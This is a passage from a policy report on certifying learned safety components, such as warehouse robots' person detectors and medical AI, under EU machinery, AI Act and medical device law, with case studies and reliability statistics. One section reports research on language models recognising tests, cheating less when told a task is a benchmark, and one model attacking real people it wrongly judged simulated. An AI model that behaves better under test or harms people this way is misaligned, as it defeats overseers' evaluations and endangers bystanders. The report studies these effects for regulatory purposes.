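Sheet 00.518 confirms the five-year limit on type certificates and counts it from the date of issue. Manufacturers cannot use these certificates until the Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, so a certificate issued on 20 July 2026 covers only four and a half years of sales.

Under sheet 00.514, a notified body for machinery may check whether high-risk systems meet the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act, as long as it meets some of the Act's conditions for such bodies. The sheet's wording comes from an AI Act provision on Section A products. The notified bodies approved the sheet in June 2025, before Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B, so it probably needs revision.

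Since January 2024, member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Regulation, each for particular categories. The Commission lists these designations in a public database called NANDO. For the manufacturer of a learned detector, the total number of bodies matters less than how many cover the two learned categories and employ people who can judge training data. In April 2025 the notified bodies had a working group on AI but had not decided whether to set up a permanent one or give the work to their existing group on safety components. Their contact list of February 2026 shows no separate group for AI.

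The same bodies may also have to assess many ordinary products. Commission officials told the expert group that a Part B manufacturer still needs outside assessment when standards are late. In March 2024, after the ruling in *Public.Resource.Org*, CEN-CENELEC stopped offering machinery standards for citation because of copyright problems. It resumed with purely European standards that October, but by April 2025 it had not fully resolved the problems for standards shared with ISO and IEC, which include most general machinery standards.

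### One type, a thousand detectors

Type-examination assumes that units of the same type are alike. This assumption is safer for a frozen model than for most mechanical parts, because software can copy the model's parameters exactly.

Models that keep learning after sale undermine checks made before sale. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 robots whose person detectors keep learning, a year later there are 1,000 different detectors, and the notified body has tested none of them.

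The Machinery Regulation does not specify what "type" means for a robot that learns. If the type includes the parameters, each robot departs from it as it learns. The manufacturer must report any modification of an approved type that may affect conformity and get additional approval for each one, which would be unworkable for parameters that change every day.

If the type instead consists of the starting parameters, the learning procedure and the limits on what learning may change, the robots still match it after a year. But the certificate then covers detectors nobody has tested. To justify the certificate, the notified body would need evidence about every detector the procedure could produce, and testing a single specimen provides very little of that evidence.

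Annex VII offers a partial precedent. When a manufacturer adapts each item in a series to an individual user, it must supply specimens that represent the range of users, and the notified body also examines the measures for adapting them. A notified body could similarly ask for detectors that had already learned for several months in bright, dim, crowded and nearly empty warehouses, which would be much better evidence than a test of one new detector. However, manufacturers know fairly well how human bodies vary, while nobody has a comparable description of how warehouses vary or which differences affect a neural network. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by freezing the detector so that it stops learning.

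### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s New Zealand adopted a national performance-based building code. It required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or propose their own. The local council, or a private certifier chosen by the builder, then had to be satisfied on reasonable grounds that the building would comply.

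Over the following years, builders put up many homes with smooth plaster-style cladding, little roof overhang and no drained gap behind the cladding. Rain entered through cracks and joints, could not drain away and rotted the timber frames. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected (possible range 22,000 to 89,000), at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

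In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May attributed much of the crisis to vaguely defined outcomes combined with weak checking. Nobody had turned "undue dampness" into a figure or test that an inspector could apply to a new wall, and a wall that will rot in five years may be dry on the day of inspection. Private certifiers also depended on builders for their business. May argued more broadly that when regulators give up control over how firms build, they need better ways of holding firms accountable for the result.

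The case is strong evidence that a required outcome gives little protection if nobody can test for it, but weaker evidence against performance-based rules in general. Prescriptive documents caused some of the damage because they had begun to allow untreated timber, which rots more easily. Vancouver also had a crisis of leaking apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s, under a more prescriptive code. New Zealand kept its performance-based code but added much more detailed guidance, including a way to score a wall's risk based on features such as wind exposure and roof overhang.

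The AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" is about as vague as "undue dampness". A hand detector that misses hands in dark gloves will also pass if nobody wears dark gloves during the inspection.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system based on documents describing a medical-grade gel. PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2012 an expert group for England's National Health Service estimated that 15–30% of PIP implants ruptured within ten years, compared with 10–14% for other brands. The group found no evidence of a long-term toxic risk from the gel.

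TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In that time it never ordered a test of the implants or inspected PIP's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

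The notified body wrongly inferred from PIP's documents that PIP was using the gel described in them. Vague requirements did not cause this error, and a prescriptive rule that named the permitted gel would not have helped by itself, since PIP was already concealing what it used. Only an assessor who tested implants or compared purchases with production was likely to catch the fraud.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices. Under module H of the Machinery Regulation, a notified body may make unannounced visits and test products but doesn't have to, and under module C it doesn't check production at all. A dishonest manufacturer could therefore get a certificate for one hand detector and install a cheaper one.

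Software is easier to swap than silicone, but the swap can also be easier to detect. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely and to make this information easily accessible at all times. An inspector could also compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. If the fingerprint of a frozen model matches the certified one, the parameters are almost certainly the same. This check would not work for a model that learns continuously, because normal learning changes the fingerprint just as fraud does.

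### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. In the laboratory a car drives on rollers and hardly steers, so the software could identify the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and time since the engine started. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but the software reduced their effect on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the US and 11 million worldwide had such software. The Environmental Protection Agency had certified the US cars before sale, based largely on Volkswagen's own test results.

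Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times.

Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Law of the Test* (2017) that performance-based rules give firms a reason to design for the test. Truck engine makers did so before Volkswagen. In 1998 seven of them settled a US government case over software in about 1.3 million engines. The software saved fuel by letting emissions rise during steady motorway driving, which the official test hardly covered.

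The Volkswagen case shows that even a precise numerical limit with a repeatable test can fail badly. The emissions test gave objective results in the *Chrysler* sense, but they described only how the car ran in the laboratory. A prescriptive rule would probably not have done better, because the cars did contain pollution controls and an inspector looking for the equipment would have found it. The numerical limit also helped outsiders expose the fraud, since they could measure the same quantity on the road. Since 2017 the EU has required road tests with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test.

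### AI models that recognise a test

Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use, or at least suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. The closest parallel to Volkswagen is an experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When a line in the instructions described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative. They come from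 a few days' work, and the comparison used only one task.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), of OpenAI, found almost the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

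A model can also become more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a security incident in which a model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. When the team recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

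Developers do not always report how large such effects are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's review linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

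These models differ from Volkswagen's cars mainly in how the behaviour arose. Volkswagen's engineers chose the signals and deliberately wrote the instruction that switched the controls. Investigators could find that instruction in the software, and Volkswagen could remove it. A learned response to tests emerges from training, possibly without anyone intending it. The developer may not know which signals trigger it and has no single line of code to delete. Further training might remove the response or only teach the model to respond to less obvious signals. A learned response can also make the test result better or worse, whereas a defeat device is built to improve it.

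The US Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing a part whose main effect is to bypass emission controls, if the person doing so knows or should know that the part serves this purpose. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer that trained a model to pass tests and behave differently afterwards. It would be harder to apply to a developer that never noticed its model doing this, although published results like these make it easier to argue that the developer should have checked.

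Intent matters much less to the person relying on a certificate, because a test result that does not hold in ordinary use is equally misleading whether an engineer or a training procedure caused the difference. Even a hand detector, which does not reason about tests, may do better in a test laboratory because the lighting and background resemble its training pictures.

The most useful remedy from the Volkswagen case is to measure in ordinary use what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison does roughly this for language models, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two results. Measuring emissions this way was fairly simple, because portable equipment can measure exhaust gas on any road. It is harder to do for a hand detector, because finding the missed hands may require a second sensor or a person to review the camera images.

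## How much testing a safety claim needs, and what an update does to it

The testing time needed to confirm a low failure rate is easy to calculate, and for many safety functions it is longer than the time between software updates. A manufacturer that updates a learned component every month therefore has to argue that evidence about earlier versions still applies to the current one. It also has to show that successive small updates have not gradually made the product worse.

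### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a warehouse robot's detector misses each person it meets with the same unknown probability *p*, and one encounter does not affect the next. The probability that it misses nobody in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

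*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the detector finds 3,000 people in a row, the upper limit on its miss rate is one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. A detector with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. To show that a robot has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for performance level d, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours of operation without one.

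| Failures per hour to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet has to run for 198 days to show a rate of 10⁻⁶. Even a robot with a true rate of 10⁻⁷, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours.

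Now suppose the manufacturer releases a new version every month. In 30 days the fleet collects 720,000 hours, which support a limit of only about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If each version starts from zero, the manufacturer will never show 10⁻⁶, even if the robots run for years without hurting anyone. A fleet of about 4,200 robots could collect 3 million hours in a month, but by then the next version would be replacing the one tested.

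The hours also count only if someone would have noticed a failure. If a robot fails to detect a person who then steps aside, its log may look uneventful. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts can check a safety monitor's decisions against what happened next. If the vehicle braked, the analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log which counts errors without recording whether each was a missed hazard or a needless stop can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

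### Rates that testing cannot reach

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose permitted probability of failure is only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

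The wait can remain impractically long even if engineers correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to 0.0008 after six. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

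Testing faster than real time helped only with slow systems. If a program received one input a minute and engineers tested it 1,000 times faster, finding the last fault would still take 42 years.

Computing speed is less of an obstacle for a frozen person detector, because a developer can run many copies on recorded images. But a robot that meets ten people an hour meets 30 million in 3 million hours. The developer would need recordings of that many different encounters, all similar to those at customers' sites, and the right answer for each.

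Combining detectors doesn't avoid the problem either. If a camera system and a scanner each miss one person in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person in one case in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object to assuming that separately written programs fail independently, because experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the most demanding requirements often exceed what engineers can demonstrate, even though the software may meet them. By a rough calculation, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, if all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends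 statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding level, but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

In the best-known calculation of this kind, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said that this fleet was larger than any known to exist at the time, and that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many were on the road.

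Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before sale. Their conclusion depends on how rare the harm is. Level d for a warehouse robot is a thousand times less demanding than a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a large fleet could test a single frozen version.

### How many patients a claim about accuracy needs

A diagnostic device may miss one case in ten and still be useful, so its manufacturer needs patients in the hundreds or thousands. The number depends mainly on how far the device's true accuracy lies from the level it has to beat. For a two-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, a standard approximation is

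*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the sensitivity to beat, *p*₁ is the device's true sensitivity and *n* is the number of patients who have the disease. Power is the probability that the trial succeeds if the true sensitivity is *p*₁. To show a sensitivity above 85% when the true value is 90%, the manufacturer needs about 363 patients with the disease.

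| True sensitivity | Patients with the disease needed to show more than 85% | People to enrol if 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 80 | about 800 |
| 90% | 363 | about 3,600 |
| 87% | about 2,400 | about 24,000 |

The IDx-DR trial, with 198 participants who had the disease, could not rule out a sensitivity below 85%.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, which looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. ContaCT found 87% of these blockages in its manufacturer's evaluation. If that is its true detection rate, a new study would need about 2,400 patients with a blocked artery to have a good chance of showing that the rate is above 85%.

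For an update, the question is whether the new version is better than the old one. The manufacturer can run both on the same scans, which takes fewer patients than testing them on separate groups because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, among all patients with the disease, the new version finds 4% that the old one missed and misses 2% that the old one found, so sensitivity rises by two percentage points. By the usual approximation for paired results, the manufacturer still needs nearly 1,200 patients with the disease for 80% power to detect the gain. Checking men and women separately would roughly double that number.

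### How much evidence carries over to a new version

Requiring testing to start from zero after every update is sometimes too strict. If a developer changes only the colour of a warning light, few people would discard 3 million hours of evidence about the person detector. But retraining the detector may change its response to almost any image. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions to support reliability claims about machine-learning components is probably infeasible, because people cannot explain well enough how the models work.

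Regulators often accept a new product if it is no worse than an old one with a good record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the 510(k) procedure for medical devices and a French rule that a changed railway system must be at least as safe as before. They calculate how strongly a belief that the new system is no worse supports a claim that it is safe.

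Their method is a form of Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and adjusts those probabilities as test results arrive. The starting probabilities are called the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

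Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old person detector misses at most one person in 1,000, and 90% sure that the retrained detector is no worse. Both beliefs are then true with a probability of at least 89%, and in that case the new detector misses at most 0.1% of people. The beliefs say nothing about the remaining 11%, so the worst prior has the new detector missing everyone. The expected miss rate is

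0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

The assessor then tests the new detector and sees no misses. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how the worst expected miss rate falls:

| Tests of the new detector, all passed | 90% sure it is no worse | Certain it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten tests make a big difference because a detector that misses everyone would fail the first one. With no history, 1,000 tests without a miss can only support a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. An expected value and an upper limit are not directly comparable, but the old detector's record clearly helps.

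After that, the result stops improving. It never falls below 0.1%, because the assessor believes both detectors could have a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, and no number of clean tests can rule that out. To get lower, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system. For example, an assessor who also gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect gets 0.0037% after 10,000 tests. That belief may be defensible for a short program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a neural network that recognises people.

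The value of the old record also depends heavily on confidence in the update. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor has a complete prior for the old system and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor needs 100,000 clean tests to support a failure probability of about 1 in 9,000, compared with about 40,000 by the ordinary calculation at 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a probability of about 1 in 38,000, which would take 175,000 tests by the ordinary calculation. A cautious assessor with moderate doubts about the update may therefore gain nothing from the old evidence.

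Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This shortcut looks cautious but is too optimistic. As the new system passes tests, the probability carried over for a very bad system soon shrinks to almost nothing, because such a system would fail. But if the old system was very bad, the new one could be moderately bad and still be no worse, and tests are much less likely to expose that. In another of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 clean tests is about three times as high as the shortcut's.

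All these results assume that the tests are independent and representative of real use, and that the new system does the same job in the same environment. Later work has loosened some of these assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses independence, and *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to other claims of improvement, such as "proven in use".

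The 90% is the hardest input to justify. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor might use 50% for an ordinary bug fix, since programmers who try to improve a program succeed more often than not. For learned models, *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) provides some evidence. It examined updates that had scored better than the current model on validation data, which developers use to choose between candidates. In five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of these updates were no better on fresh data. So 90% looks rather generous for a developer who relies on validation scores alone, although the count includes ties, where the update did not make the model worse. The tasks also measured overall performance, which an update can improve while missing more people in wheelchairs.

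### Small losses that add up

Errors can accumulate over a series of updates even if the manufacturer tests each one. A test with a 5% error rate approves an update that is just bad enough to be unacceptable 5% of the time. If ten such updates arrive in turn and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Most developers would propose some good updates, so the real figure should be lower. But a product can also get worse without any wrong approvals. If the rule allows a loss of two percentage points per update, ten approved updates can reduce sensitivity from 90% to 70%.

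How the manufacturer frames the test also matters, because "we found no significant loss" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown that any loss is within the tolerance". *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares the two for an update that is actually 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. A rule that blocks only updates with proven harm would release it 56% of the time, whereas a rule that requires proof that any loss is within the tolerance would release it 0.08% of the time. Under the weaker rule, a manufacturer can make a bad update more likely to pass by testing it on fewer patients.

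Drug researchers use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Feng and colleagues studied the same effect in medical software, after the FDA had proposed letting manufacturers release some updates under a procedure agreed in advance. In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them. They compared several approval rules on two series of proposed updates. In the first, the proposals declined gradually, each losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other, with the two measures swapping each time. In the second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

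| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, gradual decline | Final sensitivity, mixed series |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When each update was compared only with the previous version, about nine updates passed, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points, a gradual decline called bio-creep. Comparing updates with the original version prevented this, but in the mixed series it let the product lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be much worse than the one before it and still beat the original.

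The rule in the last row did well in both. A new version must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. The manufacturer also has a limited error budget. Each test uses part of it, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. Feng and colleagues prove that this limits the expected number of bad approvals in any period of fixed length. They set the limit at 0.2 over 15 time steps. A variant of the rule gives the manufacturer more budget after each proven improvement.

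This caution leaves patients worse off when the updates are good. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was 75.3% under the budget rule and 79.0% when the manufacturer released every update.

The guarantee also requires a stable patient population. When conditions changed enough to reverse which of two models was better, average sensitivity was 68.7% under the budget rule, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, because adapting to change is one of the main reasons to update a model. Feng and colleagues suggested that experts could fully review the model every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

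Bio-creep in medical AI has so far been shown mainly in simulations. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices had reported an update with new data. Manufacturers that rarely retrain their models have had little opportunity to make them worse through successive updates.

### Using the same test data again

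The approval rules above use fresh data for each test, which is expensive when experts have to establish each patient's diagnosis, so a manufacturer would like to keep using one good test set. But every result reveals something about that set, and a developer who keeps only what passes will gradually fit the model to those particular patients, possibly without meaning to.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, reports simulations of a developer who deliberately exploited this. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, testing each at a 10% error rate. In 75% of the simulations, at least one worse model passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the area under the curve had risen by at least 0.02, but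 it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

The first step of the remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. With 15 updates, there are then 32,767 possible tests, because each pass or fail may lead the developer to propose a different update next. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate equally among all of them. If the total permitted rate is 10%, each test is allowed an error rate of about three in a million, and few real improvements would pass.

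Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover much of the lost statistical power in two ways. When an update passes, they reassign its share of the error rate to later tests. They also take into account that successive versions of a model are usually very similar. In one variant, the developer specifies in advance how it expects to retrain the model, and updates that stay close to this plan are easier to approve.

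All the corrected procedures kept the chance of any wrong approval at 10% or below. In a simulation with a well-meaning developer and 800 test cases, the simplest correction approved two of 15 updates on average, and the variant with an advance plan approved 5.5. The final area under the curve was 0.75 with the simplest correction and 0.80 with the advance plan. The procedures ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerous falls in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

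Sunaryono addresses an earlier step, when the developer picks the best of many candidates. The winner's score is usually partly luck. Between 38% and 64% of updates that appeared to gain half a point or less were no better on fresh data, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than two points. Sunaryono's procedure splits the labelled data into three parts, chooses a candidate using two and tests it on the third, repeating this with each part held out in turn. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. With this procedure, the share of accepted updates that were no better fell to 1.7% or less, without any new data.

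The results come mostly from fairly simple prediction models. The procedure judges one update at a time, so losses can add up over successive updates, and a manufacturer would still need a rule for comparing each new version with earlier ones. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), on adaptive medical devices, treats what a model learns from an update and what it retains from before as separate measurements. An average score can hide the loss of an old ability if the model has also gained a new one.

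### Conditions missing from the test

The 3/*n* formula applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a fleet of robots runs for 3 million hours in warehouses where nobody uses a wheelchair, with a detector that would miss every wheelchair user. The fleet will record no failures, and the formula will give an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The manufacturer sells the robot to a site where one encounter in a hundred involves a wheelchair user. At ten encounters an hour, the robot will miss someone about every ten hours. Another 30 million hours in the original warehouses would have tightened the limit more than tenfold without revealing the problem.

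A frozen model can have this problem without any update. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies to an unchanged system in a new environment, if the assessor has grounds to believe that the new environment is no more demanding. Engineers believed this when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's navigation unit in Ariane 5. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996.

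A manufacturer can reduce the risk by sorting its evidence by condition. Salako and Muhammad's example log records the setting, weather, speed range and software version of each decision, so an assessor can count only the decisions made in the conditions of interest. Sorting makes gaps visible but leaves less evidence for each condition. If 3 million hours divide equally among ten types of site, each type has 300,000 hours, which support a limit of only 10⁻⁵. The manufacturer could then collect more hours where there is too little evidence, or restrict the robot's intended purpose to the conditions it has tested. Both depend on someone having thought of the condition beforehand, because a log sorted by lighting, speed and floor type would not show that everyone the robot met was on foot.

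## When a product that has changed counts as a new product

When a product changes, the law mostly allows only two outcomes. Either the original certificate or clearance still covers the product, or it counts as a new product and somebody has to assess it again, sometimes with a notified body or regulator. Statisticians, by contrast, can choose how much weight to give old test results when they evaluate a new version.

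A manufacturer that retrains its detector monthly would face twelve assessments a year if every retraining led to a new one. It would probably retrain less often, and customers would keep a model with known faults. But if retraining never led to a new assessment, a certificate from 2027 could still cover a detector in 2032 whose parameters had all changed since the test.

When a changed product needs a new assessment, manufacturers can keep tests and documents for aspects of the product that the change does not affect, according to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, cites this guidance. An engineer who fits a stronger motor to a press can list the unaffected aspects, but this is much harder for a retrained neural network.

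### Four legal tests

Under Article 3(16) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is a *substantial modification* only if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

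Suppose a factory speeds up a power press and now needs a second light curtain, which requires altering the safety controls. If the manufacturer did not plan for the speed increase, it is a substantial modification. If the factory only has to move the existing curtain further back, the speed increase probably isn't a substantial modification, even though the risk rose by the same amount.

EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) gives the European Commission's reasons for the rule. Owners often modify machines to add a function or improve performance, and if someone substantially modifies a machine without the manufacturer's agreement, it may no longer meet the requirements. The drafters seem to have been thinking more of customers modifying machines in their own workshops than of manufacturers sending out software updates.

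Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose. This test has no condition about guards. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

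These two articles do not apply directly to machinery, and they are not among the AI Act provisions that the Commission has to reflect in the Machinery Regulation. Machinery will therefore probably keep its own test.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a wider test for devices whose technical documentation a notified body has certified. The manufacturer needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, its performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. The notified body can require a new assessment or just add a supplement to the certificate. CERRE points to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, which uses a flowchart and examples to separate significant software changes from others. The guidance covers older devices, which manufacturers may keep selling under their old certificates only if they make no significant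 change to the design or intended purpose. Under this guidance, a changed algorithm is generally significant and a minor bug fix is not.

In the US, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer makes this decision itself and records its reasons, which FDA inspectors may later examine. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change meant to significantly improve safety or effectiveness is also likely to need a new 510(k).

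| Law | A change needs fresh assessment or approval if it | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | increases risk and makes specified kinds of protection necessary | The manufacturer foresaw or planned it |
| AI Act | affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose | The provider foresaw or planned it in the first assessment |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | could affect safety, performance or conditions of use | None for changes that were merely foreseen |
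| US 510(k) rules | could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use | FDA has authorised a plan that covers it |

### The AI Act's grace period

The AI Act has a separate exemption for high-risk systems already on sale when its duties begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a retinal screening program before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling copies without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. After a significant change to the design, the company must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

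It is not clear how large a change has to be. The AI Act's original preamble treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for a substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment under the Act, and a program from before August 2028 may never have had that assessment.

The grace period also gives manufacturers a reason not to improve their products. Suppose two companies sell similar screening programs in June 2028, and a year later one of them releases a retrained version that finds more disease. That company may have to show an appropriate level of accuracy under Article 15, while its competitor can keep selling its less accurate program without doing so.

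### A frozen model in a new warehouse

The tests give different answers in four common situations. The example product for the Machinery Regulation is a warehouse robot that uses a learned model to detect people. The AI Act's test is applied to the same robot only for comparison. The example for medical device law is a program that screens photographs for eye disease.

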